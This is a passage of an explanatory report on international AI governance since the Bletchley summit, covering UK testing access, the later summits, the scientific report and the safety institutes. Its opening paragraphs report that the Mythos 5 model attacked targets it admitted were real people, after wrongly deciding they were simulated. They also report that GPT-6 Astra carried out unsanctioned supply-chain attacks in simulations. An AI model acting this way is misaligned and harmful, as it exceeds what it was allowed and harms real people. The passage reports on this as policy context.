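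*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. After the incident, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and AISI changed its security.

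Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, but that conflicts with the reports about Claude 3. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, but only days earlier OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI later reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

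On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). The request was consistent with the 2023 statement, in which governments took responsibility for models developed in their own countries.

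The Trump administration withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

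As of late 2026, AISI's early access is best documented for OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft signed a testing agreement with AISI in the spring (Insurance Journal, 2026). Google and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews by the American government, but that does not oblige them to give Britain the same access.

### Whether Britain has passed a law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues noted that the new government had not delivered it. The government still had not done so by early December 2026.

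The government did propose something narrower in October 2026. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which still listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in British law. It also listed the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory reporting of incidents and a power to stop dangerous development or use.

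Ministers replied that an international agreement should come first. They hoped to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safeguards (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He argued that British rules could do little about an industry concentrated in the United States and China, and might cut Britain off from new models (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). He told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (quoted in Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026)).

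Reynolds's argument has some force. Britain could forbid companies to sell untested models there, but it could not make them hand over a model against Washington's wishes. The outcome would depend on whether developers valued British customers enough to comply, which nobody has tested. But having no law also has drawbacks. In September 2026, a request from the White House was enough to put AISI's access in doubt. A single jurisdiction can also legislate on parts of the problem. California already requires frontier developers to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks, although it has the advantage that many of them are based there.

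### Sunak and Musk at Lancaster House

On the evening of 2 November 2023, after the summit had closed, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk for about 50 minutes at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. Musk's new company, xAI, was one of the ten companies that participated in the testing statement. The audience was mostly invited guests from the technology industry. Downing Street let some reporters watch but not ask questions. It barred television cameras and supplied its own footage. The public could watch the conversation on X, the social network that Musk owned.

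Sunak asked Musk what governments should do about AI, whether inviting China had been right, and what would happen to people's jobs. Musk compared government to a referee in sport. He conceded that developers would find regulation annoying, but said that nobody proposed to play matches without a referee and that governments had a proper role in protecting public safety. He thought AI would probably do more good than harm, but that the chance of disaster was above zero.

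Musk thanked Sunak for inviting China and said there would be little point in the exercise without China. He said the objection he heard most often to regulating AI was that China would ignore the rules and take the lead. This was welcome support for Sunak after the row with his own backbenchers.

Musk's prediction about jobs attracted the most attention. He expected AI eventually to be able to do everything, so that people would work only for personal satisfaction. He imagined a "universal high income" instead of a basic one, and said finding meaning in life would become a challenge. Sunak replied that he believed work gave people meaning, and he preferred to describe AI as a "co-pilot" that helps workers. Neither explained how a country would move from an economy where people need jobs to one where work is optional, the question that had most concerned the unions left out of the summit.

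Critics thought Sunak had behaved more like a chat-show host or a fan than a prime minister. Gill cited a Guardian columnist who called him "more starry-eyed than a SpaceX telescope", and noted suggestions that Sunak might one day want a job in Silicon Valley, like the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, who had joined Meta. In October 2025 Sunak, who had since lost office, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic and said he would give the money to charity.

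In Sunak's defence, he had persuaded Musk, the owner of an AI company, to argue in public for government oversight, and their friendly conversation probably reached more people than the testing statement did. But Sunak needed Musk's goodwill, which made it hard to press him on what xAI would let the new institute test, and the reporters who might have asked had to stay silent.

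## The later summits, the scientific report and the safety institutes

By the end of the Bletchley summit, South Korea had agreed to co-host a smaller, virtual summit within six months, and France had agreed to host the next in-person summit about a year later. The attending countries had also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, and Britain and the United States had each announced an institute to test frontier AI systems.

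Two measures that governments announced that week did not come out of the summit, though governments may have hurried both because of its date. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the American government. President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. The G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on the same day as Biden's order, after talks that had begun under Japan's presidency in May.

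### From Seoul to Geneva

Each host chose its own title and agenda, and the word "safety" disappeared from the title after Bletchley.

| Summit | Main text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and a ministerial statement | Endorsed both | Endorsed both | Endorsed neither |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Refused | Refused | Endorsed |
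| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The Seoul summit stayed closest to Bletchley's subject. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders set innovation and inclusiveness alongside safety as goals for AI policy. Ten countries and the EU endorsed it, the same governments listed in Bletchley's safety testing statement. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued their own statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not endorse the statement.

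The ministers said they would work out at what point the risks of a frontier model become severe. As examples, they said a model might help someone without a state's resources to build a chemical or biological weapon, or might evade human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit. Shared thresholds would have filled one of the main gaps in the Bletchley Declaration, but the Paris statement contained none.

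Companies went further than governments in Seoul. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu AI from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to assess the severe risks of its models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model. Each also agreed to publish a framework setting this out by the Paris summit.

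This was firmer than the safety testing statement, because a company that published nothing by the deadline would clearly have broken its word. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites a tracker that civil society groups released after the deadline. By their count, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

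Not all of that compliance was due to the commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before the Seoul summit. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft released theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline prompted them to publish.

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, where safety was a minor subject. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement mainly about access to AI, its environmental cost, its effects on work and the danger of concentrated markets. In a short passage on safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments. The change partly addressed complaints from unions and campaigners in 2023 that Bletchley neglected jobs and corporate power. President Macron also used the summit to promote investment in French AI, which he put at €109 billion.

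The United States and Britain refused to endorse the third summit's main statement, apparently for different reasons. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government, which had started the series, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security, a subject close to Bletchley's own.

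Both governments rejoined the signatories in New Delhi. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, counts 89 signatories to the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States and China, but describes China's presence at the summit as limited. It also calls the event the first large AI gathering in the Global South. India organised the summit around seven themes, including safe and trusted AI. The signatories welcomed several voluntary projects, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. None of this required governments to restrict anything, which probably made the declaration easier to sign.

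Companies made new promises in New Delhi too, this time to publish anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages. Both could be useful, especially in countries where developers have tested their models least. Neither promise limits what a company may build, whereas the Seoul commitments did so on paper.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The series now has far more participants than it had at Bletchley, but they have not agreed on thresholds for severe risk.

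### The International AI Safety Report

The report has kept closer to its original purpose than the summits have. According to the UK government's statement on the report, published on 2 November 2023, the countries at Bletchley agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" account of the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The report was to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations.

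Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, chairs the report. About 100 experts contribute to each edition. Some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations have nominated members to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The writers released an interim version in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 for the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026 for the New Delhi summit.

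The first edition sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use includes cyber-attacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include biased or unreliable output as well as loss of control. Systemic risks, which come from wide use of AI, include job losses and the dominance of a few companies. The countries that commissioned the report mentioned neither job losses nor corporate dominance in the Bletchley Declaration, so the report covers more of the summit critics' concerns than the declaration does.

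AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report, so the writers issued two shorter updates between the full editions. By February 2026 they judged that evidence for several risks had "grown substantially" and that methods of managing risk were "improving but insufficient". Both quotations come from *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (Osman, 2026), which criticises the American government's response to the second edition.

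The United States had backed the first edition but not the second, which China, Britain and the EU backed. Osman cites an article in TIME in which Bengio said that American officials had given feedback on drafts but "declined to sign the final version". Bengio called the decision largely symbolic because the report did not depend on American support, but said a wider consensus would be better.

The reason is unclear. Osman sees the refusal as part of a general retreat from international cooperation and from any constraint on American AI companies. The first half of that explanation fits badly with the United States' endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration later that month, which shows it was willing to sign some international texts on AI. It may have objected to this one's subject or findings, but it gave no public explanation that would settle the matter. The comparison with the first edition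 also needs care, because that edition came out nine days after Trump took office and American officials did their part of the work under Biden.

There is some evidence that governments have used the report. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe a July 2026 meeting of policy experts held under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. According to their summary, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to report incidents in four risk categories, and these provisions draw on the International AI Safety Report and a report the state commissioned. Participants also said that the international report's three groups of risks appear in Chinese AI law and influence how officials there track risks.

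The Californian example is stronger evidence, because readers can compare the law with the two reports. The claim about China comes from unnamed speakers, and Chinese lawmakers could have chosen such broad categories without the report. If the claim is right, the report has influenced a country that joined neither the testing statement nor the Seoul texts. Neither example shows that a government adopted a rule it would otherwise have rejected.

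### The American institute and the international network

Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The Declaration encouraged governments to build their own expertise but did not call for national institutes by name. The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an existing federal agency, and took much of its early work from Biden's executive order. In 2024 it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their models.

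The international network can be traced more clearly to the Declaration, in which countries resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network for research on frontier safety. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that endorsed the leaders' declaration also signed a statement of intent to connect their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They began testing models jointly to compare their methods.

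Kenya's membership made the network slightly broader than the group that had agreed the testing statement, but China was still outside it, which is a narrow reading of "internationally inclusive". Leaving China out has a practical case, because institutes that test whether a model can help with weapons or cyber-attacks handle findings they would not want to share with a rival. But it also gives the members and Chinese researchers fewer ways to agree on how to test for the same dangers.

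Some of that contact continued through *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the China-based World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had chaired one of the summit's roundtables, co-led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had led the review that graded companies' safety policies. The paper credits the United States with promoting the network of institutes, but describes global governance as fragmented and calls for a framework centred on the United Nations.

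The institutes' names and purposes changed after Trump returned to office. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

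Despite the names, governments appear to have stayed interested in testing frontier models, judging by the American record. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, adding to its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. All five companies had taken part in the Bletchley testing statement, and the American government now had a more specific arrangement with each of them.

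An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June complicated CAISI's position. It creates a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the scheme, while NIST has only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run separately. They also note that the order does not specify what officials should test for during the 30 days, beyond whether a model falls under the scheme.

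The American government has therefore adopted Bletchley's idea of state testing before release, but largely for national security reasons. That makes it harder to carry out the other half of the 2023 plan, in which governments would share their results. National security and sharing came into conflict in September, when the White House tried to delay British access.

### Whether Bletchley began a lasting process

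The favourable view is that Britain started a new kind of international forum. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a January 2025 Oxford Martin School memo whose lead authors included Lucia Velasco and Robert Trager, counts the Declaration, the Seoul company commitments and the scientific report as the series' early achievements. It attributes them to the summits' unusual format, regular schedule and ability to obtain concrete commitments from both governments and companies. The memo predates the Paris summit, where the main text contained little on frontier safety and two of the leading AI governments refused to endorse it.

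By July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues had become more worried. In an update, *One Year Later* (2026), they welcome the growth in participation and the announcement of hosts through 2028. But they find that the series still depends on informal arrangements, an improvised secretariat and the host's preferred agenda, all of which limit its long-term effect on policy. This helps to explain what happened to the Seoul thresholds, since no permanent staff were responsible for bringing an unfinished promise to the next meeting.

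Velasco and colleagues recommend a lasting secretariat, agendas coordinated from one host to the next, and technical meetings alongside the public event. They also want two tracks of participation, so that a summit can welcome nearly everyone without giving up detailed work on frontier AI. This would formalize a pattern that Bletchley's two days roughly followed and that Belfield saw across the series. Bengio, who co-wrote the briefing, has an interest in the series because it provides the occasion for his report, but the weaknesses the briefing lists are visible in the summits' own record.

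The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that publishes an expert assessment every five years, gave a harsher assessment in its latest report, published on 10 November 2026. The British computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired the report's panel (Stanford HAI, 2026). *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Lucy Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions. One is that AI governance is fragmented, and that governments increasingly treat it as a question of national security and agree on little about its direction.

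The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, gives a blunter account, taken from the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri. In this account, the panel found that the declarations since Bletchley had no legal force and no effect on norms, and that attention had moved from safety to economic benefit. The panel also faulted the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and thought effective rules would be possible only if the two cooperated. The wording has been translated twice, so the general argument is more reliable than any particular phrase.

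Much of that argument is hard to dispute, since the declarations have no legal force and their subject did change between Seoul and New Delhi. But the claim that they had no effect on norms goes too far. Few companies published frontier safety frameworks when Sunak's government asked for them in 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do so in Seoul, and the practice is now common among leading developers. California has since made this kind of disclosure compulsory. The summits were only one cause of this change, but an important one.

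AI100 and Velasco and colleagues also disagree less than they seem to. Velasco and colleagues accept that the process might last and still produce little, but they think better organisation would help. A secretariat could stop promises from lapsing, but it could not make the United States and China agree on what to promise, and AI100 reportedly considers their disagreement the decisive obstacle.

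### Other initiatives of 2026

The largest rival to the summits that followed Bletchley is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states. The UN's work on AI is separate from the summits. The General Assembly created the Dialogue to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement, and the UN secretary-general had appointed an advisory body on AI a week before Bletchley.

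The two lines of work overlap in the UN's new scientific panel, a group of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel declines to recommend policies. Its first report also repeats an argument from Bengio's earlier report, that governments need evidence before they act but clear evidence may arrive too late.

Tanner and colleagues describe how participants differed on the purpose of the UN dialogue. In more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent working-level officials. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate lasts three years.

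The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, but they are now building separate groups that did not come out of the summit. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring growth in AI at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Several experts at the July meeting feared that the two groups would deepen a division into rival blocs.

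The November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is closer to Bletchley in subject, but it did not come out of the summit series.

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that people from technology companies, government and academia developed the ten principles in confidential discussions, and that Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the launch. The principles, which are not binding, require humans always to remain in control of AI. The guidelines refer to "potential existential risks", a phrase the countries at Bletchley had avoided. Private participants can agree on such wording more easily than 28 governments can.

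The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a more official plan. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so he will need the consent of both, as Sunak did for the Bletchley Declaration, which required much less of them.
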